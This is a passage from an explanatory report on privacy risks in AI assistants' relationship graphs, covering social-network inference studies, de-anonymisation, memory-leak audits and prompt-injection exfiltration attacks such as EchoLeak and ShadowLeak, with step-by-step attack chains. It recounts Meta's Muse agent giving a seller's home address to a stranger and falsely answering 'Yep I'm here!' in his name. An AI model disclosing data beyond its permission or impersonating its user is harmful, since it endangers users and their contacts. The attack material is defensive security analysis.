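An attacker who already knows a person's identity can use their ties to guess what they are like, because friends tend to resemble one another, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Homophily in MySpace*, an exploratory study of 2,567 members of that social network, compared members with friends who had commented on their profiles. It found resemblance in ethnicity, religion, age, marital status and sexual orientation, among other traits, but not in gender. Knowing someone's friends therefore helps an attacker guess some traits but not others.

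Suppose that 10% of people have some trait, that 30% of their friends share it, and that people with and without the trait have the same number of friends on average. Count each friendship twice, once for each friend. People with the trait then account for 10% of the total, and 70% of their friendships are with people without it, which makes 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 of the total. Those same friendships also make up 0.07 of the total when counted for the people without the trait, who account for 0.90 of it. So 0.07/0.90, or 7.8%, of the friends of people without the trait have it.

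Now take a contact whose own trait is unknown. We know about ten of this person's friends, and four of them have the trait. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely this result is in each case:

- If the contact has the trait, the likelihood is proportional to 0.30⁴ × 0.70⁶ = 0.000953.
- If the contact does not, it is proportional to 0.078⁴ × 0.922⁶ = 0.0000227.

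The first number is about 42 times the second. Before we looked at the friends, the odds that the contact had the trait were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 42 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, which is a probability of 4.7/5.7, or about 82%. The estimate rises from 10% to 82% even though most of the known friends lack the trait, because four out of ten friends with the trait is far more than a person without it would normally have.

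The estimate depends heavily on how many friends have the trait. Three would give 48%, and five would give 96%. A mistake about one friend can therefore raise the estimate from 48% to 82%. Even at 82%, nearly one in five people with this pattern of friends would not have the trait.

The calculation also treats the friends as independent: once we know whether the contact has the trait, knowing whether one friend has it doesn't help predict whether another does. But a person's friends often know each other and met in the same place. If the four friends with the trait all belong to one choir, the contact may know them through an interest in singing and not have the trait. Counting those four as only two independent friends, and leaving the other six as they were, would lower the estimate from 82% to 24%.

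Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried this kind of guess on sexual orientation. In a 2009 paper, whose abstract FlowingData quotes, they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network. They found that gay men had, on average, about seven times more gay friends than straight men did. They used this difference to fit a logistic regression formula that estimates the probability that a man is gay from the share of his friends who say they are gay.

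The evidence for the formula is thin. According to Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users*, the students could not check all their predictions and relied partly on their own knowledge of people's lives outside Facebook. DaniWeb's *Does the Internet Know You're Gay?* counts 1,544 straight, 21 bisexual and 33 gay men among those who had stated their orientation. The Escapist reported that the method worked less well for lesbians and bisexual people.

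Because the data included so few gay men, even a good classifier could be wrong about most of the people it picked out. For example, one that recognized 30 of the 33 gay men and wrongly picked only 5% of the other 1,565 would pick 78 men who were not gay, more than twice as many as it got right. An employer or relative who acted on the list would harm both groups, by exposing the gay men and by treating the others as gay when they are not.

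The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found only seven studies that tried to infer sexual orientation from online data, and only two of those used network data.

### People who never joined

The men in the MIT study had chosen to use Facebook. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) asked whether a network could make similar guesses about people who had no account. The idea that it could is called the shadow profile hypothesis. A shadow profile is a record of a non-user built from information that users provide, including contact lists in which the non-user appears.

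Garcia tested it on Friendster, a social network that no longer exists. According to the course slides *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, he used its first 20 million users, about 3 million of whom had public profile information. He went back through the network's history, treated people who had not yet joined as non-users, and predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status from the information and contact lists of existing members. He then checked the predictions against what these people put on their profiles after joining.

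The predictions improved as the network grew and as members became more willing to share their contact lists. The two effects multiplied each other. For example, a person might have 100 friends. If 10% of them join a network and 20% of those who join share their contact lists, the network receives that person's details from two friends. If both percentages double, it receives them from eight.

An earlier Friendster study by Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer, *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), also looked at members who had kept some details private. Gizmodo reported that the study's algorithms predicted sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Those figures are not comparable with results from a yes-or-no test, where random guessing would be right half the time. Garcia and three colleagues later found a similar pattern for location. They studied 1,017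 Twitter users and their contacts, and used friends who had joined before a person to predict where that person lived. The errors were smaller for people with more friends who shared their contact lists.

The contacts of a social network's members can also reveal ties between non-members. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) predicted whether two non-members who both knew the same member also knew each other. They used only members' confirmed ties to each other and their email contacts outside the network, and concluded that this was enough to infer a substantial proportion of the ties between non-members.

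Garcia's non-users all eventually joined Friendster, and people who never join a network may have different kinds of friends. He showed that social networks could make shadow profiles, but Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* notes that his results do not mean they are doing so. It adds that he used only basic, public information. In 2013, though, a bug at Facebook revealed private information about 6 million users, and some discovered that the company had linked mobile numbers to them without their knowledge.

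### How much friends' posts predict

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) concluded that a person's friends alone provide 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting what that person will write. The figure concerns words, not traits, so it is easy to misread.

Bagrow and colleagues collected about 31 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. They estimated how uncertain a user's next word is, given earlier posts. An uncertainty, or entropy, of *h* bits is equivalent to a choice among 2*ʰ* equally likely words. A typical user's own past posts gave *h* ≈ 6.6, or a choice among about 97 words, from a vocabulary of about 5,000. From the entropy, they calculated that the best possible method would predict the next word correctly about 53% of the time on average.

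They next replaced the user's own posts with those of the user's friends. With eight or nine friends, the upper limit was as high as it had been with the user's own posts. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of friends gave a limit of 60.8%. Adding the user's own posts raised it only to 64.0%, so the friends' posts alone gave 95% of the combined limit.

Much of this accuracy has little to do with friendship. When Bagrow and colleagues used strangers' posts instead, the limit still reached 51.2%, because people who write in English share many common phrases and discuss the same news. That is 80% of the accuracy achievable with all the available posts, and friends' posts account for about three quarters of the rest. But predicting someone's words doesn't necessarily reveal private facts about them. For example, predicting that Farah will write "morning" after "good" reveals nothing about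 her health.

The study also estimated an upper limit on prediction accuracy, and did not build a predictor that reached it. It covered only active accounts with 50 to 500 followers. The 60.8% figure is an extrapolation, because no user had more than 15 friends in the data. The study supports the modest conclusion that someone who deletes an account leaves useful information about themselves in the posts of friends who stay.

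### What carries over to an assistant's graph

All of these researchers had to infer a name or a trait that was missing from their data. A relationship graph built by an assistant usually contains both. A thief could read about Farah's lymphoma on her page, without using Bayes' rule to infer it. Homophily would not have helped much anyway, because lymphoma does not generally cluster among friends. For anyone whose page is full, the graph reveals more than the networks in these studies, and most of the inference is unnecessary.

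People with nearly empty pages are better protected from one user's graph than these studies suggest. Joan's graph covers only the people around her. She may know 3 of Owen's 80 friends, and she knows them through her own connections, so a guess about Owen's religion or politics based on them would partly describe Joan's circle. In the worked example, we assumed that the known friends were typical of the contact's friends, which made them strong evidence. The people in a single user's graph usually aren't typical.

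This protection disappears if someone combines many users' graphs. Owen's football teammates, colleagues and sister may all use assistants, and their graphs together could cover most of his life, though he has never used one. The provider is in the best position to combine them. Meta keeps each user's pages on a separate machine, which protects contacts as well as users, as long as Meta does not bring the pages together for some other purpose. If assistants spread as Friendster did, Garcia's result implies that the coverage of people like Owen would grow faster than the number of users.

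One user's graph can also help an attacker identify people in a different dataset. Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack needs seeds, and Joan's graph lists real people by name and the ties between them. If a phone company released its call records without names, a thief with Joan's graph could look for four people whose calls match the ties among Joan, Ruth, Owen and a mutual friend. A few stolen graphs from different parts of the network might provide enough seeds to start the spread. Nobody has tried this with graphs from assistants, but the thief would have better information than the researchers assumed, because a person page also records the type of tie and when it began.

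### When removing names protects a contact

Providers have reasons to share what assistants learn. Muse already passes on de-identified lessons, and a provider might also want to give researchers relationship graphs with the names removed. Whether this protects contacts depends mainly on what else the recipients know.

Backstrom and colleagues compare the hope behind anonymisation to receiving a complete social network of Mars, where even true names would not matter because nobody on Earth knows any Martians. But the people most likely to hurt Joan's contacts do know them. Graham knows who in his team is often away on Tuesdays, and Owen would recognize a description of his own separation. A stranger with a web search and a language model can now find out some of what Graham and Owen know.

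An attacker may not need to work out which record belongs to a person. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that if several anonymous records fit someone and all have the same sensitive value, the attacker learns that value. If the only three records that could be Farah's all mention cancer treatment, the attacker knows that hers does too.

Removing more than names does help. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models had difficulty identifying people in anonymised court decisions. But they also cite work by Xin and colleagues in which commercial tools for removing personal details from medical records and chatbot conversations left enough context for an attacker to infer sensitive facts. Conversations with an assistant about friends are probably closer to the records and chats Xin and colleagues studied, because the circumstances that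 make a story identifiable are often why the user needed advice.

A lesson that describes nobody's circumstances is safe to share, however much the recipient knows. Contracts and laws that limit who may receive the data and what they may do with it can also protect people, but only if recipients follow them.

For statistics, Backstrom and colleagues recommend that the holder keep the network and answer questions about it, adding a small random error to each answer. This can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the answers would be almost equally likely whether or not one individual's data were included. A researcher could ask how many users have a page on somebody with a food allergy and receive a slightly wrong but still useful figure. The errors have to grow as people ask more questions, because many accurate answers together could reveal the records behind them.

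For relationship graphs, the provider would also have to decide whose data the guarantee covers. If it covers one user at a time, the random error is large enough to hide Joan's graph but may not be large enough to hide Farah, who may appear in the graphs of thirty friends. To protect her, the error must be large enough to hide everything the thirty graphs contain about her. Written lessons are even harder to protect, because a provider can't add a small random error to a sentence. It could instead share a lesson only after many users' assistants had arrived at it. Those users would have to be strangers to one another, because otherwise the assistants of Farah's thirty friends might all produce the same lesson about her.

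## Assistants that disclose personal details without being attacked

An assistant that writes messages for its user has to work with real names and addresses, whereas a provider can strip names from data before sharing it. In late September 2026, Muse gave a stranger the home address of one of its users and arranged for the stranger to visit.

The user was Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto. He had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand sales, and let Muse deal with buyers as an experiment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, describes the sale. One Saturday a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, and Muse immediately replied that it was. Muse agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Several hours later Usman arrived at the building with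 his wife and daughter.

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes its times from a message that Muse later sent Robb. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and wrote several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not there. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised in Robb's name, with the excuse that he had "got tied up". Robb says he didn't know anyone was coming, and that Muse first asked him about the sale after Usman had arrived.

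Usman thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. Robb had expected Meta to mark Muse's messages as coming from Muse, and complained that Muse was "almost imitating me". A label would have given Usman a reason to check with Robb before driving over. Labels would matter even more to a friend. If Joan's assistant sent Farah an unlabelled message asking how Tuesday went, Farah might answer frankly because she thought only Joan would read her reply.

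### What the seller had approved

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered two choices, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose the second, thinking Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. According to Bot Mutiny, that choice let Muse answer all his later Marketplace messages using the information he had provided, including the address.

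David Singleton of Meta wrote publicly that in similar cases the company had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and had correctly asked for permission. After speaking to Singleton, Robb said Meta had told him it would make the choice clearer. Muse's own explanation to Robb, however, was that he had supplied the address and approved automatic replies separately, and that "I incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to send buyers the address. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour can be plausible but wrong, though this one fits what Robb says about the settings.

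Meta has a reasonable point, because a buyer can't collect a keyboard without knowing where to go. But a seller would normally give out the address after agreeing to be at home at a certain time, and Muse sent it before Robb had agreed to anything.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He says it gave the address to five people. If he is right, telling Muse to stop did not override the permission he had already granted.

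### The weakness of approval prompts

Meta has stricter approval rules for purchases than for messages, although a bad purchase can sometimes be refunded and a disclosed address can't be taken back. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Robb's one tap approved every future Marketplace message, regardless of content or recipient.

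Asking about every message would be safer in theory, but users would soon stop reading the requests, as Meta's executives warned. An assistant could ask less often and more usefully if it asked about disclosures instead of actions. Asking "May I give your home address to Usman, who wants to come at nine?" would have stopped this sale, and Muse could have sent "Yep still available!" without asking anyone. To ask this, the assistant must first notice that an address is sensitive and that Usman is a stranger.

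Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, recommends that users check who can receive what an agent writes, since "anyone who messages me" covers far more people than "people I approve". He also suggests meeting in a public place for sales. This is good advice for protecting the user's own details, which were the only ones at risk in Robb's sale.

A confirmation prompt protects the user's contacts less than it protects the user. If Joan's assistant drafts an email to Graham that mentions Farah's treatment, the prompt goes to Joan, and Farah never sees the draft. Joan may approve it because she is in a hurry or thinks Graham already knows.

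### Shared chats that strangers could find

Muse also let users share a conversation by sending someone a link. In October 2026 researchers at Claroc reported that people who had never received such a link could find shared conversations. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the researchers accessed 6,800 conversations, some of which included internal company documents. *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claroc found the addresses of 6,800 conversations. Researchers can find an address without opening the page, so it is safer to treat 6,800 as the number of conversations at risk than as the number read.

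Meta suspended the sharing feature while it considered changes. According to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026), Claroc had reported the problem to Meta on 8 October and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Visitors had not needed a Meta account to read a shared page. After the suspension, Claroc rechecked 40 pages and none opened.

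These users had chosen to share something, so the exposure is narrower than a leak of everything Muse stores. But a person who shares a link usually has one reader in mind. Joan might send Ruth a conversation about how to help Farah through chemotherapy, and a stranger who found the page would learn about Farah's illness. The title alone could reveal it, and the titles of some shared chats may survive in old internet records even though the pages are gone.

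### An audit of five assistants

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) looked for disclosures systematically, whereas Robb's case and the shared chats became public because somebody noticed them. In June and July 2026, they tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each about 83 attributes, including health, money, family and home address. The values were unusual, so an assistant that produced one had probably remembered it rather than guessed it.

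The researchers planted these facts in two ways. In the first, a program chatted with the assistant about ordinary tasks and mentioned the facts along the way, without asking it to remember anything. In the second, the program pasted in a text, such as an email or a note, that contained the facts and a phrase like "remember", and then asked for help with the text. A person might do the same when they only want a summary of a forwarded email.

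ChatGPT stored 81% of the attributes after the ordinary chats and 84% after pasted text with the memory phrases. Claude's share rose from 31% to 47%, and Copilot's rose most, from 40% to 65%. The phrases also weakened a safeguard in Claude, which stored no identifiers, such as legal names and phone numbers, after the ordinary chats but half of them after the pasted texts.

For the email test, the researchers used Gemini because it was the only one of the five that completed tasks by itself, such as sending an email. They planted the facts with the pasted texts and left all of Gemini's memory on. They counted a leak when the recipient's inbox received a fact that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation, since it could only have come from memory.

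Gemini sent 59 of the attributes, or 71%, to the recipient at least once. They included the names of family members, the mother's maiden name, the home address, heavy drinking and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Gemini also disclosed that the invented user had come out as gay and that the family had then cut off contact and disinherited them. That is as much about the relatives as about the user, and a real family might object to an assistant passing it on. Only about 10% of identifiers were exposed.

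Jarin and colleagues also report a 31.9% leakage rate, which is the share of Gemini's responses that sent the recipient the particular attribute being tested. It does not mean that Gemini leaks something in a third of the emails it writes for ordinary users. The gap between 31.9% and 71% shows that Gemini often withheld a fact on one attempt and sent it on another, so a single test without a leak is weak evidence that the fact is safe.

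Jarin and colleagues rightly call the email test a proof of concept. It covered one product and used fictional people, and the researchers had planted the facts with phrases that encourage the assistant to store them. They also assumed prompts that were either hostile or carelessly worded, so the test does not isolate what happens when everyone means well. It shows that a commercial assistant can carry facts from memory into an email to an outsider, but not how often this happens in normal use.

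The audit suggests that users are unlikely to prevent such leaks by inspecting the assistant's memory first. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the facts they had stored from ordinary chats, and ChatGPT displayed about half. The researchers then deleted all memories and chats, waited 48 hours and asked directly about each attribute. ChatGPT still disclosed facts from ordinary chats in 26.7% of responses, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini, although Claude and Gemini both disclosed some facts from pasted texts. If Joan deleted everything her assistant knew about Farah, she could not be certain from the settings page that it was gone.

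### What a recipient can work out

An assistant can also reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel booking for someone with diabetes. The assistant never mentions the condition, but asks the travel coordinator for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A coordinator with ordinary general knowledge can guess from these requests that the guest has diabetes.

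To measure this, Huang and colleagues invented 10 users and gave each a memory of 27 harmless statements, then added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, high blood pressure, a religion or money trouble. The model under test answered a routine message about travel, meals or a meeting. A second model, playing a curious but honest recipient, guessed the user's sensitive attribute from only the message and the reply.

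Some guesses would be right by luck, so the researchers also had the model answer from the same memory without the three sensitive records. They generated five replies in each condition and calculated:

leakage = (share of cases where the recipient guesses the attribute from any reply written with the records) − (share where it does so from any reply written without them)

If the recipient guesses diabetes in 30% of cases with the records and in 4% without them, the leakage is 26 percentage points. The researchers counted only tasks that the model could complete without acting on the sensitive records, so none of the leaks in the results were necessary to complete the task.

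They ran every model twice, first with a general instruction to personalise its replies and then with one to protect privacy. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies named the attribute, and the leakage when the recipient had three guesses.

| Model | Named, general instruction | Inferred, general instruction | Named, privacy instruction | Inferred, privacy instruction |
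|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Telling a model to be discreet is clearly worth doing. Three of the five models almost stopped naming the attribute, and the share of replies that met all the user's real requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. The instruction reduced hints much less. Gemini-3.8-Flash stopped naming the attribute altogether, but its inferred leakage fell only from 19.4% to 16.3%. An evaluation that searched the replies for forbidden words would have found no leakage from this model.

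Allowing three guesses overstates the leakage, because a recipient who lists diabetes third has not really learned that the user has it. With one guess, the first three models still had leak rates of 13.0% to 21.0% under the privacy instruction. The chance of a leak in a single reply would be lower than any of these figures, because each case had five replies. However, the simulated recipient knew nothing else about the user, whereas a real colleague has probably noticed other clues, such as the user avoiding wine or going home early, that could make guessing easier.

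Many of the hints came from the models trying to be helpful. They asked for low-salt food, pasteurised cheese, blackout curtains or a seat near the toilets, and a user with the relevant condition might well be grateful. Huang and colleagues argue that an assistant can often meet the need discreetly, for instance by asking whether the room has a fridge but not mentioning medicine. It could also ask the user first. Asking about a specific detail is a better use of an approval prompt than asking for general permission to send messages, because the user can see exactly what the recipient could guess.

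*InferPriv* tests secrets about the user, so its percentages may not hold for contacts, but the mechanism easily carries over to them. If Joan's assistant helped Graham plan the team day and, out of kindness to Farah, asked the venue for a quiet room where somebody could lie down, Graham could guess that the room was for her.

### Small leaks over many messages

A disclosure that is unlikely in one message becomes likely over many messages. *CIMemories*, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests how a model handles stored facts across many situations, such as applying for a loan or financing a mortgage. A fact that is appropriate to share in one situation may be inappropriate in the next, so the model has to decide again each time, and each decision adds another chance of error. *InferPriv* takes part of its invented users' backgrounds from this benchmark.

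If each message independently has a chance *p* of disclosing a fact, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose five of Farah's friends know about her illness, and each has an assistant that sends ten messages a month in which it could come up. With a 1% chance per message, the chance that at least one of the 50 messages discloses it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over three months it is 78%. Messages from the same model are not really independent, and if its mistakes cluster in a few kinds of task, the chance of at least one will be lower. Each friend would still see only their own assistant, which is right 99 times in 100, while Farah's risk comes from all five.

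Messages that are harmless individually can also disclose a personal detail when read together. Joan's assistant might suggest dates to Graham for a series of meetings and avoid Farah's treatment days each time, without giving a reason. If the missing dates are six Tuesdays, always a fortnight apart, they look like medical appointments. No check that reads messages one at a time would catch this pattern.

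### Why the recipient matters

Suppose Farah has told Ruth about the lymphoma, and Ruth has offered to drive her home from the hospital. Joan's assistant can write to Ruth that the treatment finishes at four, because Ruth needs the information and Farah would want her to have it. The same sentence in an email to Graham could damage Farah's career.

A ban on mentioning anyone's health would protect Farah's privacy from Graham but leave her waiting at the hospital. If the assistant could share anything useful for the task, she would get home, but it might also tell Graham why she can't make the team day, because the reason is useful for planning it. The two messages contain the same sensitive fact and differ only in who receives it, which a filter that looks for medical words can't take into account.

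The assistant therefore needs to know that Ruth is already in on the secret and that Graham is Farah's manager.

### Rules for each relationship

Sun and colleagues built *EP-Mem* to apply such knowledge, using a policy file of trust levels and default audiences. The lowest level, L0, contains only the user. Any event that fits none of the user's categories is assigned to L0, so it stays private until the user decides otherwise.

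For each stored event, the system works out who may hear of it in three steps, which the paper writes as

V* = B(W(V_base))

V_base lists the people and facts that the default audiences allow. W adds exceptions, such as people who took part in the event. B then removes anyone a request for secrecy excludes.

Joan might allow information about her friends' health to be shared with her closest circle, which includes Ruth. V_base would then allow Ruth to hear about Farah's treatment. W would add Farah, since the treatment is her own. If Farah asked for it to be kept secret at work, B would bar Graham, even if Joan later moved him to a more trusted level by mistake.

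An answer may combine facts that different people are allowed to know. Joan's colleagues may be told that Farah is away on Tuesday, for example, but only Ruth and Farah are allowed to know why. *EP-Mem* limits the combined answer to people allowed to know its most private part. It then rewrites the answer for each recipient, omitting or blurring what that person isn't allowed to know, so Ruth would get the time and place, while Graham would learn only that Farah is away. If it can't disclose anything, it politely deflects the question. It has to do this carefully, because if an assistant freely discusses everyone else's health but declines to discuss Farah's, Graham could infer that she has a health matter to keep private.

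On Sun and colleagues' own test, the system put 94.0% of events in the right privacy category. It also reduced a score for leakage in answers to different audiences from 0.738 to 0.180 (a 75.6% drop), and to 0.136 after it adapted to the user's habits of speech. Its decisions about who could know what also improved but remained much less reliable, so deciding who may hear a fact seems harder than judging how sensitive it is.

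The system still gets about a third of those decisions wrong, so it is not ready to send messages unsupervised, though it might be good enough to choose which drafts the user should check. The blurred versions also need the kind of test that Huang and colleagues devised, in which a reader tries to guess what is missing. "Farah can't do that Tuesday" is a sound answer if it is sent once, but if it is sent every fortnight, the reader could guess that she has a regular appointment.

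The rules also take effort to set up. Sun and colleagues think this is manageable, because users need detailed rules only for a few close relationships. Keeping unsorted events private by default helps with everyone else. But Joan may not know that Farah minds one colleague hearing about her illness much more than another.

All of this requires a relationship graph, and *EP-Mem* needs a more revealing one than an ordinary assistant does. The graph records levels of trust, as well as who has heard the truth about an event and who has heard a cover story. Sun and colleagues store these labels separately from the memories, which would help if a thief copied only the memories. Someone who obtained both would know what Farah is hiding, from whom, and what those people believe instead.

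## Theft from connected assistants: EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

A thief can obtain Joan's relationship graph without her password by getting her assistant to send it. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the thief puts text in something the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the assistant wrongly treats it as instructions.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one run of text. When Joan asks for a summary of the morning's email, the model gets the provider's rules, her request and the emails together. It should follow the rules and the request and only read the emails, but it can't reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by fixing which parts of an input are commands and which are data. Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025) that ordinary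 language has no such fixed structure to check.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data through an assistant, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An assistant connected to accounts such as email or a calendar usually meets all three. If Joan's assistant could read strangers' emails but could not send data out, a hostile email might spoil her summary, but its sender would receive nothing.

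In October 2025 Meta turned these conditions into a guideline for developers, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent that works unsupervised should meet at most two of the three, and an agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Muse needs all three to answer a buyer or rearrange a dinner, so its safety depends on that oversight.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could steal them by sending the employee a single email. The company named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

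The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question later that led it to retrieve the email along with internal material. Reddy and Gujral describe four protections that failed one after another:

1. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let the email through because it read like a normal business request.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them, so an answer could include a link whose address contained the stolen information.
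3. A link needs a click, but the chat window loaded images automatically. An image at the attacker's address therefore sent the information without one.
4. The window accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen an ordinary answer with, at most, a broken image. Copilot could not send email by itself. EchoLeak shows that an assistant allowed to read mail but not send it may still leak data, which its users might not expect.

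According to SC Media, an attacker could have taken Outlook email, stored files and Teams chat history. An assistant would build a graph of someone's working life from the same sources. SC Media also reported that Aim Security rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published the details on 11 June. The full repair took five months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*.

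The only recorded use of EchoLeak to exfiltrate data, meaning to move it out of a system to someone who should not have it, is the researchers' own demonstration. Microsoft says that nobody exploited the flaw and no customers were affected. However, *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a survey of deception through agents' memory, calls EchoLeak an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration".

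### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that works through many sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to a Gmail account. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware told OpenAI about a flaw in Deep Research that they called ShadowLeak.

The attack worked only if the victim had connected a mailbox and asked Deep Research to go through it. The victim did not have to open the hostile email, which hid its instructions in text that a person would not notice. In Radware's demonstration, the agent found an employee's name and address in a different email and sent them to the researchers by opening a URL that contained them.

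EchoLeak relied on the victim's chat window to load an image. With ShadowLeak, the agent opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or an employer's network could not detect the data leaving. Radware tested Gmail but warned that the method could work with other connected services, including Outlook and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and Radware published it in September. Neither company has reported a theft from a real user.

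In January 2026 Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, a successor to ShadowLeak. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. ZombieAgent instead supplied a set of complete web addresses, which the agent opened in an order that spelled out the data. The researchers also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that the attack continued in later conversations. They had the agent collect email addresses from the mailbox, which gave them a list of people the victim knew and to whom the attack could spread. This was also a demonstration, and OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability in December 2025.

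### Flaws in Muse

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September 2026. With the user's permission, it can read files, messages, notes and the calendar on the computer. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in it. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that malware already on the Mac could change an undocumented setting to redirect the traffic from Muse's dictation feature and capture the token, a kind of digital pass, that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone.

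Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta stressed that an attacker could not use the flaw remotely, and Wardle replied that a criminal could trick a user into pasting a command that would let the attack begin. Both points are correct. The flaw did not bypass the protections in Meta's cloud, but a thief with the token may not have needed to bypass them, because Muse shows its files to its user and would have treated the thief as Joan.

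That same month, The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) described another flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. An outside researcher had reported it for a reward. Meta rated it at the third-highest of five severity levels and made its safety warning clearer. Koebler found that less than two weeks before launch, Meta's engineers had urgently begun repairing weaknesses in the isolation of these machines. One unnamed person at Meta complained to him of "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive breach inevitable. Those claims come from one person, though Meta's managers acknowledged the repair effort in an internal post.

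The security firm NebuSec gave the demonstration closest to the theft of a relationship graph on 20 November 2026. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a hostile web page opened in Muse could copy the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and could also alter them. Muse did not ask the user for approval.

The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in Linux, the machine's operating system, and took full control of the user's machine. This gave them the saved files, stored passwords and Sentinel, the program that decides what may leave the machine. They did not reach any other user's machine. NebuSec says Meta has fixed every weakness the researchers found. Meta has not confirmed this, and NebuSec does not say whether anyone stole data before the repairs. The researchers did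 not single out the pages on people, but an attacker who controls the whole machine can read them.

### Getting memories out by asking

Some attackers can steal stored data just by questioning the assistant. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two agents that stored earlier users' requests and reused them as examples. Each agent's memory held 200 requests. With 30 prompts, the researchers extracted 50 requests from an agent that searches medical records and 26 from one that shops online.

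Muse's separate machines would block this version of the attack, because Joan's agent has no other user's requests to reveal. But outsiders can still question an assistant that answers messages for its user. Matt Robb's Muse wrote back to anybody who asked about his keyboard, and a buyer could have asked about other things. No one has measured how much of a person page an outsider could extract this way.

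Storing information as a graph changes what leaks. In graph-based retrieval, software gives the model people or things and the ties between them, instead of passages of text. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that such systems can leak less of the original wording but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of entities and relationships. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (2026) describes an automated attacker that chooses each question based on earlier answers. It recovered up to 90% of the entities and relationships in the graphs it attacked. That was the best result, on graphs built from collections of documents, so it shows the method is a threat but is not an estimate for Muse. Protecting the original wording would do little for Farah, because the relationship "Farah, has, lymphoma"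 is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

### What a finished graph adds to a stolen mailbox

The security firm Security Arsenal argues that a single compromise of an agent's memory "yields a curated dossier". A thief who steals only Joan's mailbox has to work out that Graham is her manager, that she and Owen are arguing over a deposit and that Ruth is the person she trusts most. Her graph already records each person's role, how close they are to her and any dispute between them.

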